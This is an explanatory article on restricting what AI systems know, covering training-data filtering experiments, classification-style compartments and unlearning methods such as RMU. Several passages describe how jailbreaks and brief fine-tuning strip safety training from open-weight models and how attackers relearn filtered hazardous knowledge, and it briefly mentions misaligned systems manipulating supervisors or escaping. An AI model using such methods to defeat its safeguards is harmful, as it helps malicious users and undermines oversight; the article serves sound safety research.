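# Restricting what an AI system knows: methods, limits and costs

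## What it means to restrict what an AI system knows

Knowledge restriction is an approach to AI safety that limits what an AI system has learned, what it can look up and what people tell it, so that the system cannot misuse or give away information it never had. More commonly, developers let a system learn nearly everything and then train it to decline dangerous requests. Most work on restriction concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, which learn from very large amounts of text.

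Suppose a company wants to build an assistant for vaccine researchers. It should explain how the immune system recognises a virus, help to plan an animal study and summarise the latest papers, but it should not help anyone make a virus more dangerous. The company could try to leave out weapons-related knowledge, but vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists viral vector research among the biology topics of WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Several licensed vaccines are viral vectors, in this case harmless viruses that carry a gene from a dangerous one. Knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses is called dual-use knowledge, and it causes most of the difficulty in restricting what an AI system knows.

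### Where a system's knowledge comes from

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger, they run a huge amount of general text, much of it from the internet, through the model. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that it predicts each next word a little better. The experimental models that O'Brien and colleagues trained have 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Whatever a model has learned about influenza is spread through its weights along with everything else, rather than stored in a separate file. In fine-tuning, the developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions.

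Once in use, a system can draw on three sources of knowledge, and different methods act on each.

When the vaccine assistant has no documents to consult, it can answer only from the knowledge in its weights. Data filtering limits that knowledge by removing chosen text before pretraining begins. Narrow training goes further and teaches the model only one field, or omits a whole subject. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Removable modules concentrate sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can detach.

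The next source is the text a system reads while it works: the user's question, attached files and search results. Engineers call this text the context, and they call supplying documents to the system retrieval. Administrators can restrict the context by limiting which databases, websites and files the system can reach. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data, which models could until then only read. The difference matters because an administrator can withdraw a document that a model only reads, but after training, the document's content is in the weights and withdrawing the document does not remove it. Restricting training data does not restrict the context either. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without dual-use biology could still use such material when it appeared in the context.

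The last source of knowledge is reasoning. An assistant that was never trained on a dangerous protocol may still know enough virology and laboratory technique to reconstruct it. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a 2023 research agenda on removing capabilities by Stephen Casper, later joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*. The reader wrote that if hazardous knowledge sat in particular documents, developers could simply delete them. Knowledge that a model can put together from many harmless texts, such as ordinary textbooks of biology and computer science, is harder to remove. Short of making the system less intelligent, developers can only limit its reasoning by removing the facts it starts from. Another commenter saw some value even in that, because a model that lacks the finished fact may have to work towards it in explicit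 written steps, which a monitor could more easily catch.

### Why refusal leaves the knowledge in place

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning in which developers show the model examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests. Many companies add output filters, separate programs that check the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. A vaccine assistant with both safeguards still has its knowledge of weapons, though to an ordinary user it may look exactly like one that has none.

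Casper's essay explains why fine-tuning removes so little of what a model knows. Fine-tuning rewards or corrects a model's outputs but does not act directly on what the model has stored, and large pretrained models are very resistant to forgetting things that fine-tuning merely leaves unused. Several studies he cites examined the internals of models before and after fine-tuning and found the original mechanisms largely unchanged, with something like a thin wrapper around them.

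People can get past the wrapper in two ways. The first is a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers anyway. Defences against attacks of this general sort improved during 2025, but according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The second way is to fine-tune the model again. Casper cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. O'Brien and colleagues report that even techniques designed to withstand such tampering have consistently failed within several hundred training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights.

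Whether an attacker can freely retrain the model depends on who holds the weights. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can monitor traffic, run filters and block abusers. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives attackers a more limited way to retrain the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it. They have no reason to install the output filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the provider's usage policy is then "a document, not a control", and someone in the user community can strip out the safety training in an afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the problem affects capable systems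 too.

Restriction is therefore most useful for open-weight models, where users can remove almost every other safeguard. For closed models, it adds another layer behind the filters. It is not permanent in either case, because a determined owner can teach the model the missing subject, a process known as relearning. But filling a real gap takes an attacker more work than undoing a refusal, which only requires uncovering knowledge that is already present. The attacker has to find the dangerous material, assemble it and train the model on it at length, and someone able to do all that has less need of the model.

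### Malicious users and misaligned systems

People who propose restriction have two aims, which they do not always distinguish. One is to deny help to malicious users, such as a would-be bioterrorist who asks the vaccine assistant for advice. The other is to deny a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) the knowledge it would need to do harm by itself.

Refusal training is weakest when the system is misaligned, because it depends on the model's disposition to refuse, which is then in doubt. Restricting what the model knows does not depend on that disposition. Casper makes the related point that testers can correct only the misbehaviour they provoke before release, whereas a model that lacks a capability also lacks it in situations the testers did not foresee.

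The aims also call for different omissions. To guard against a bioterrorist, the developer of the vaccine assistant would leave out methods for enhancing pathogens. The developer might care more about leaving out knowledge of computer intrusion, or of how to manipulate the assistant's supervisors, if the aim is to guard against the assistant itself. Casper lists virology and nuclear physics among the subjects that some high-stakes systems could do without, along with human psychology and certain programming skills. One reader of the essay proposed adding the abilities to self-improve, to escape and to alter one's own goals. Omissions that guard against the system itself are much harder to accept, since a coding agent, for example, will write insecure code if it doesn't understand computer security.

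Malicious users and misaligned systems also pose different threats. A malicious user may have textbooks and a budget for retraining, so a gap in the system's knowledge has to survive tampering. A misaligned system may have neither, but it may reason well enough to infer the missing knowledge from everything else it knows.

### From "stunting" to "safely-scoped" models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an early version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. According to John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom divides methods of controlling such a machine into motivation selection, which shapes its goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Refusal training is closer to motivation selection. Capability control includes "stunting", which means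 running the machine on slow hardware, cutting its memory, or limiting the data it receives.

Bostrom was doubtful about restricting what a machine knows. He argued that a machine stunted too much is just another piece of unintelligent software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. His example of withheld data is a machine that processes only facts about the chemistry of peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. A dataset that looks narrow to people may contain circumstantial evidence about many other subjects, through connections nobody has noticed. A sufficiently intelligent machine might also work out a great deal by pure deduction, with hardly any data.

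These objections apply fully to a superintelligence. They are weaker, but not negligible, for a system that reasons about as well as a good graduate student. AI systems have been moving steadily towards the case Bostrom had in mind. In 2026, for example, they proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

Casper's essay applied the idea to language models that already existed. He proposed "safely-scoped" models, which would "know what they need to know for the intended application and nothing more". He allowed for broad systems, since many applications need broad knowledge, but held that no system needs to know everything. Scoping can work like a whitelist, which keeps only what the task requires, or like a blacklist, which targets particular dangerous material. The whitelist also covers dangers that nobody has listed, but it reduces usefulness more. Besides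 facts, Casper includes skills and tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, among the things a developer might remove, though in 2023 he knew of little work on removing skills. The distinction between facts and skills matters for the vaccine assistant, since growing a virus in the laboratory is at least as much a skill as a set of facts.

Much of the essay's lasting use is in its account of what success would require, which Casper illustrates with a model scoped to exclude bioterrorism. Such a model should

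- fail a test of knowledge for making new pathogens, including when the test is in a language with little training text;
- go on failing after jailbreaks, and after fine-tuning on a small amount of dual-use biology;
- give little help to a would-be attacker even with the relevant papers in its context;
- hold no trace of the knowledge that researchers could extract by examining its internals;
- still pass the AP biology exam, an advanced test for American school pupils, and remain a good general assistant.

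He adds that any method should at least work better than telling an ordinary model to pretend it does not know. The requirement about papers in the context is the strictest on the list, because it requires a model that cannot readily learn the subject even when someone is teaching it.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

Governments restricted what their own staff could know long before developers did the same with AI systems, and AI researchers have borrowed some of their vocabulary. For example, *Examining Data Compartmentalization for AI Governance*, by Mitchell, Kairouz and colleagues, uses "data compartmentalization" for several techniques that give developers finer control over which data a model learns from and which it uses when it answers.

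The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out the American classification system in its modern form. Its three levels depend on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. An earlier presidential order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), defines need to know as a judgement by someone who already holds the information that the recipient requires it for an authorised government task, so high rank or a high clearance is not enough. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few senior officials can create special access programs,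 which are closed bodies of information, or compartments, with a reasonably small number of members.

In 1973 two researchers at the MITRE Corporation began to turn rules of this kind into mathematics, so that a computer could enforce them. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a general model of a computer system with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". In the form that later became standard, every person and every document carries a label with two parts, a level *L* and a set of compartments *C*. One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

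(*L*₁, *C*₁) dominates (*L*₂, *C*₂) if *L*₁ ≥ *L*₂ and *C*₁ ⊇ *C*₂.

Under the "no read up" rule, a person may read a document only if the person's label dominates the document's. Under the "no write down" rule, a person may write to a document only if the document's label dominates the person's.

Suppose Ana and Ben work in a government laboratory. Ana's label is Secret and Ben's is Confidential, both with the compartment "vaccines". Ben cannot open Ana's Secret report, because that would be reading up. Ana can read Ben's Confidential notes but cannot add to them, because a Secret fact might slip into a file that Ben and his colleagues read. This ban on adding to the notes applies even if Ana is honest, because it also has to stop a malicious program running under her name. Neither of them can open a Confidential file in the compartment "weapons", because they are not in that compartment,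 even though their levels are high enough.

### Where the comparison with secrecy breaks down

The rules also work well for the text an AI system reads during a task. Before a document enters the context, an ordinary program can compare the document's label with the user's and block the document if the user is not allowed to see it.

These rules carry over badly to a model's weights. Under "no write down", a model trained on both Ana's report and the weapons file should carry a label that covers both, and should then write nothing that Ben may read. Intelligence agencies face the same difficulty. In Fortune (2026), the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond said that when every analyst's AI assistant knows all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window". His example was an analyst of Iraq, who has no reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.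 An assistant that had learned from both sets of files would give that analyst access to both.

A deeper difference is that anyone can copy a downloaded model a thousand times and retrain each copy until one reveals what it knows, which nobody can do to a cleared official. The clearance system relies on officials keeping secrets, sometimes for decades, and supports this with character checks, signed agreements and the threat of prosecution. Refusal training similarly relies on a model withholding what it knows. Restriction instead tries to keep the model from having the knowledge at all.

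The information a developer would restrict also differs from what a government classifies. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Most of what a developer would keep from the vaccine assistant is in published journals. Restricting the assistant cannot hide this information, so the aim is only to avoid giving every user patient, expert help with finding the scattered pieces, understanding them and correcting mistakes. The right test of a restricted model is therefore how much it helps someone who already has a library and a search engine.

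Government secrecy fails in three familiar ways, and any method of restricting what an AI system knows can fail in the same ways. First, people work out withheld facts from permitted ones. For this reason, the classification order lets officials classify a compilation of harmless items when the combination reveals something that the individual items do not. Second, officials withhold far too much. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), calls over-classification "rampant" and describes it as a problem under both Democratic and Republican administrations. Third, secrecy sometimes keeps information from people who need it, as would happen to a vaccine researcher whose AI assistant could not recognise a dangerous virus in the data.

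## Removing hazardous text before training

Filtering the training data is the earliest step at which a developer can restrict what a model knows. The data contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers have to use a program to select which ones to delete. How well filtering works depends on how often the program makes mistakes and how much a model can learn from the dangerous text that remains.

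Several companies mentioned filtering in 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed, how it did so or how it checked the result. *Deep Ignorance* was an attempt to carry out and document the whole process publicly. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a filter, trained models with and without it, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

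### A keyword list and a classifier

Filtering out dangerous biology requires a definition of it. The team borrowed one from WMDP, a test that comes with two collections of published papers. The forget set has 24,453 papers on the hazardous subjects that the test covers, and the retain set has 66,360 papers on general biology. A good filter would delete training documents that resemble the forget set and keep those that resemble the retain set.

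The first stage of the filter is a list of keywords. The team had a large language model read about 15,000 of the hazardous papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term, on its own, related to biological risk, and the team dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms include "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics". Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.

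In tests, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test set. With terms like these, it could easily flag an article about how flu vaccine is made.

A second stage can keep such articles in the training data. A classifier, which is a small language model, reads each flagged document and scores how likely it is to be hazardous. The team trained it on nearly 200,000 labelled examples. The forget set contains only scientific papers, but a lecture or a web page can teach the same facts, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles and added these to the examples. A classifier is much slower than a keyword search, but this one reads only the flagged documents, so the filter added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

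The threshold the developer sets determines how much text the classifier saves from removal. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so they set the classifier to remove any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed about 5% of documents in the last part of the training data, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

The researchers then trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and more examples of questions and instructions. They trained the filtered models on some documents twice so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The "strong" filter, the harshest version, deletes everything the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. This removes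 8% of the web pages and 9% of the final mixture. The "weak" filter treats the web pages the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP is easy to game. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868.

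They also turned most of the test into fill-in questions, which show the model the question without any options. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrects for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Because the model cannot compare the options, it gets less help from clues in their wording.

| Filter | Multiple choice (%) | Fill-in (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
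|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only ("strong") | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, with classifier for the final mixture ("weak") | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | |

On the fill-in questions, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, though some of that may come from test-taking skill. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test and is probably due to random variation in training.

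A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed biology quizzes, leaving the model unused to multiple-choice questions. To test this, the team gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points and the gap stayed the same, so the filtered model seems to lack the facts.

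However, the unfiltered model did not have much expertise to lose. The team trained it only until it reached about 50% on the full test, and other open models of similar size scored higher. WMDP also does not measure whether a model can help someone carry out an attack, which takes laboratory skill and planning as well as facts.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next simulated an attack by someone who has downloaded the model. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the forget set, which includes the papers that experts used to write the test questions. The fine-tuning went through the set twice, covering about 300 million tokens in 10,000 steps, and took 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models recovered some of the knowledge but still scored well below the unfiltered one. The longest comparable attack in the earlier work they surveyed ran for 3,000 steps,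 and most were far shorter.

Filtering also withstood harmless retraining. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. A company that adapts the vaccine assistant to its own documents would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

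O'Brien and colleagues ask whether withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is enough, and concede that 10,000 is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers hope instead that attackers will struggle to find good training material. WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues infer from this that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert help.

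That estimate is the weakest part of the argument. The $200,000 paid for both exam questions and collections of papers, but the attack that restored some of the knowledge used only the papers, which anyone can find through PubMed, the public index of medical research. Dangerous instructions may be much harder to collect than the harmless stand-ins in WMDP. But the authors acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such a dataset relates to the harm it does.

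They also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers in two versions, one with errors subtle enough to fool a layperson and one with obvious errors, and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. The false papers did little to slow relearning and often raised the models' scores. The authors suspect that training on so much text that sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

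Filtering seems to work for only some kinds of unwanted behaviour. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and found that it withstood retraining only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart. Their explanation is that a fact about a virus comes from a few documents and can be removed by deleting them, whereas a model can learn rudeness or willingness to comply from almost any text, because neither depends on precise information. If that is right, filtering is a poor way to remove a tendency such as deceptiveness, one of the things Casper had hoped to remove from models.

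### A third of what, exactly?

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They reported that filtering cut hazardous knowledge by 33%. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%.

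Those figures agree once the 25% that a guesser would score is taken off both:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model thus kept about two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Its score was 2.9 points lower. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among the four options, the unfiltered model knew the answer to about 12 questions in 100, and the filtered one to about 8. The margin of error on each score is 0.4 points, so the drop is very probably real, but it is small, and the unfiltered model's score was already low.

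The same calculation for *Deep Ignorance* gives a reduction of 42% to 50% on multiple-choice questions and a nearly total reduction on fill-in questions. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and different selections of questions. Both found little or no damage to general ability. At their chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in chemistry and biology, prose, code or general knowledge, but their mathematics results were noisy.

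Chen and colleagues' work on the filter may be more useful to other developers than their headline figure. They compared six ways of detecting hazardous text, testing most of them on artificial documents written by a language model. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, which did almost as well. They also tried having the large model check whatever the small one had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, although the extra check should have made the filter more accurate. The researchers think that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents on which the large model had done so well. A developer therefore cannot be sure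 that a filter works until someone has trained a model on its output, which is by far the most expensive way to test it.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Both experiments deleted whole documents. This discards harmless text when a long article contains one hazardous paragraph, and it leaves that paragraph in the training data when the filter misses the article. Even occasional phrases can matter. GPT-2, an early language model released in 2019, learned some French from the few French phrases in its English training documents.

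In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, which they used as a safe substitute for weapons knowledge, while keeping its knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

The researchers first needed a program to identify medical tokens. This requires context, since "virus" may refer to influenza or to a computer virus. They used an interpretability tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out 600 that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed some activity in these features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. This method was too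 slow to run on the whole training set, so they used the labels to train a small model that classifies each token using the text on both sides of it.

They tried two ways of withholding the medical tokens. Under *loss masking*, the tokens stay in the text, but the training program does not adjust the model's weights based on its predictions of them. The model doesn't learn when to produce the word "catheter", but it may still learn something about catheters because it uses the word as context when predicting the harmless words that follow. *Removal* prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder that carries no information, although this leaves gaps in the text.

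Either way, the model still trains on the harmless rest of each document. To compare this with deleting whole documents, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, filtering from 3% to 50% of the tokens. When models did equally badly on medicine, those trained with token filtering did better on biology than those trained with whole documents removed.

The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance level on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects. When the researchers asked them common health questions, their answers were about a tenth as likely to be correct as an unfiltered model's, and some were nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

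### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's best-known figure is that token removal causes a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine. The calculation starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If *C* is the computation that went into training the filtered model, and *C*′ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers, then

slowdown = *C* / *C*′.

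A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. At the same model size, deleting whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

Both figures were smaller for smaller models. A language model's loss falls roughly as *C* to the power −*b*, where *C* is the computation used to train it and a larger *b* means faster improvement. Filtering lowers *b* for medical text. A filtered model still gets better at medicine as it grows, but more slowly than an unfiltered one, so the gap between them widens.

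The 7,000-fold slowdown calls for some caution because it appears to depend on extending a trend line beyond the measurements. The models in the study range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the training recipe Rathi and Radford used, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the largest model took somewhat less than a thousand times the computation of the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one smaller than any in the study. The much larger effect of token filtering is clear without this extrapolation.

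The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need, because someone who retrains a filtered model starts with a system that already knows English and biology and only has to add the medicine. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Compared with a leading unlearning method, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after removal. The advantage of document filtering is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering beat other safeguards more than tenfold, but removal does about as well as that paper would suggest.

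In this test, filtering left larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts than it left smaller ones, but retraining the larger models to recover took a smaller share of the computation used in their original training. Larger models also needed proportionally less retraining under the other safeguards, although filtering weakened more slowly than unlearning as models grew.

When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting far more text and training a larger model on what remains, but this makes the model somewhat less able in every subject. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that any filter misses.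 They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, which is about the largest size tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

Results are less encouraging for protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins rather than from text. Biologists use them to predict or design new proteins. These models are usually small and open-weight, so filtering is one of the few safeguards available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measured how much computation it took to restore the lost ability in models of several sizes trained with different levels of filtering. The UK AISI's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

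### What developers do

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies now do some basic filtering as part of their safety work. The best-documented case is gpt-oss, the open-weight model family that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI used the filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful content from the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their normal share.

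Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether halving the biology data in gpt-oss's training had made a difference. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide what they knew. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than its general ability would predict. It did not, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

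O'Brien remarked at the time that this was hard to reconcile with his own results and Anthropic's, but the experiments differ in an important way. *Deep Ignorance* deleted nearly all the text its authors could find on a narrow subject, while OpenAI halved the amount of text on a broad one. A large model trained on half as many accounts of a fact will usually still learn it. Wallace and colleagues also compared two separately built models rather than a matched pair. Their result is weak evidence about deleting a subject, but good evidence that removing some of the text on it achieves little. They add that, for the same reason, attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

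OpenAI has said less about later models. For GPT-5, it mentions "rigorous filtering" of its data, removing personal information, and screening out harmful or sensitive content such as sexual material involving minors. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes two open-weight models that OpenAI fine-tuned from gpt-oss. Because the fine-tuning added no data on biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI carried over its earlier estimate of the worst that an attacker could do.

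Other developers have taken up the idea. Meta says its Muse Spark model refuses requests about biological and chemical weapons because of data filtering, later safety training and guardrails around the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines describes separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research question it is still working on.

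The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, also covers filtering. It lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure for the most capable models, alongside others such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, but does not require it. Under the code, a developer's safeguards should withstand deliberate attack, including fine-tuning, and should suit how the model is released. An open-weight developer would find it hard to meet that standard with refusal training alone.

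### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who had led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that he worried the paper had been too optimistic. He did not withdraw any of its results. He said the paper had shown what filtering could do but should have tried harder to show how an attacker would defeat it, by fine-tuning the model on the missing subject or putting the relevant papers in its context.

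The paper had reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien has since changed his mind about how much they matter. In 2025 he argued in a footnote that a model which needs a search tool to find dangerous facts offers an attacker little, because the attacker could use the same tool directly. He now thinks he was generalising from the chatbots of that summer. He knows how to program, yet he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who already has the papers could still gain a great deal from a system that reads them, plans the work and corrects mistakes. The argument is persuasive, and it weakens the case for any method that removes facts but leaves general skill intact.

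O'Brien's larger worry is that companies treat filtering as a full solution. He wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable. In his view, open-weight developers lack the science of making models resist tampering, rather than the will to apply known methods on a larger scale. He urged them to invest in that science now, before concern about dangerous capabilities puts the future of open models in doubt.

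One reader replied by asking which companies were treating filtering this way, having seen little about it from open-weight developers. AISI's summary partly answers this, reporting that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Another reader thought the concern was misplaced, arguing that companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the name of a strong one. O'Brien replied that this claim was too strong and cited Kimi K3.1 Pro as an important model. The reader agreed that the model Moonshot was demonstrating mattered, but doubted that the weights it eventually published would be from the same model. A third reader said they had become less pessimistic about filtering.

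Some of the research that O'Brien asked for has begun. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They pretrained models on text without medical material, but at intervals they showed the model some medical text and adjusted its weights to make its predictions worse, which is called gradient ascent. To make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical research as well as an unfiltered model, an attacker then had to fine-tune it on more than 20 times as many tokens of such text as with filtering alone. Gradient ascent is also commonly used to make a model unlearn a subject after pretraining, but the effect is then much easier to reverse.

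## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

Filtering works only before pretraining, but developers often discover a hazard later, during testing of the finished model or after its release. Retraining on filtered text would mean repeating the most expensive stage of development. Unlearning instead alters the trained model, usually through a short round of fine-tuning.

Researchers first pursued unlearning to protect privacy. Under the "right to be forgotten", people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company would like to remove those records from a model without retraining it. The resulting model should exactly match one trained without the records. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser goal for safety work. The model should lose a whole unwanted ability from a small set of examples of it. These examples, called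 the forget set, need not have been in the training data.

Unlearning can also remove knowledge that a model gains after pretraining. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API may add dangerous knowledge to it, and the provider can run unlearning on the fine-tuned model before deploying it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed this use. Most later work relies on the test introduced in that paper and tries to outperform its unlearning method.

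### WMDP as a test

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of hazardous knowledge, because publishing a list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous.

To test whether such a stand-in works, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The model they tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They argue that a low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one, because a model without the facts probably cannot help an attacker, while a model that has them may still be unable to combine them into a plan.

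The test has weaknesses beyond the guessable answers that O'Brien and colleagues found. Some questions depend on the same information, and some test a skill rather than a fact, so researchers who needed independent facts had to make a smaller version. The biology forget set also comes from the same papers as the questions, so a method can score well by suppressing only what is in those papers.

The choice of topics to unlearn is also debatable. Li and colleagues included viral vectors because they thought wide public access to the subject was unlikely to be of much value, although they recognised its importance for gene therapy. The developer of a vaccine assistant would weigh the value of that knowledge differently. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

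### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), corrupts the activations when the text is hazardous and leaves them unchanged otherwise.

The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one for reference and fine-tunes the other to minimise a loss with two parts:

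forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² over the tokens *t* of the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of the retain set

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here *h*(*t*) is a token's activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀(*t*) is the token's activations at the same layer of the frozen copy. The vector *u* is a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and *c* sets how far along *u* the target lies.

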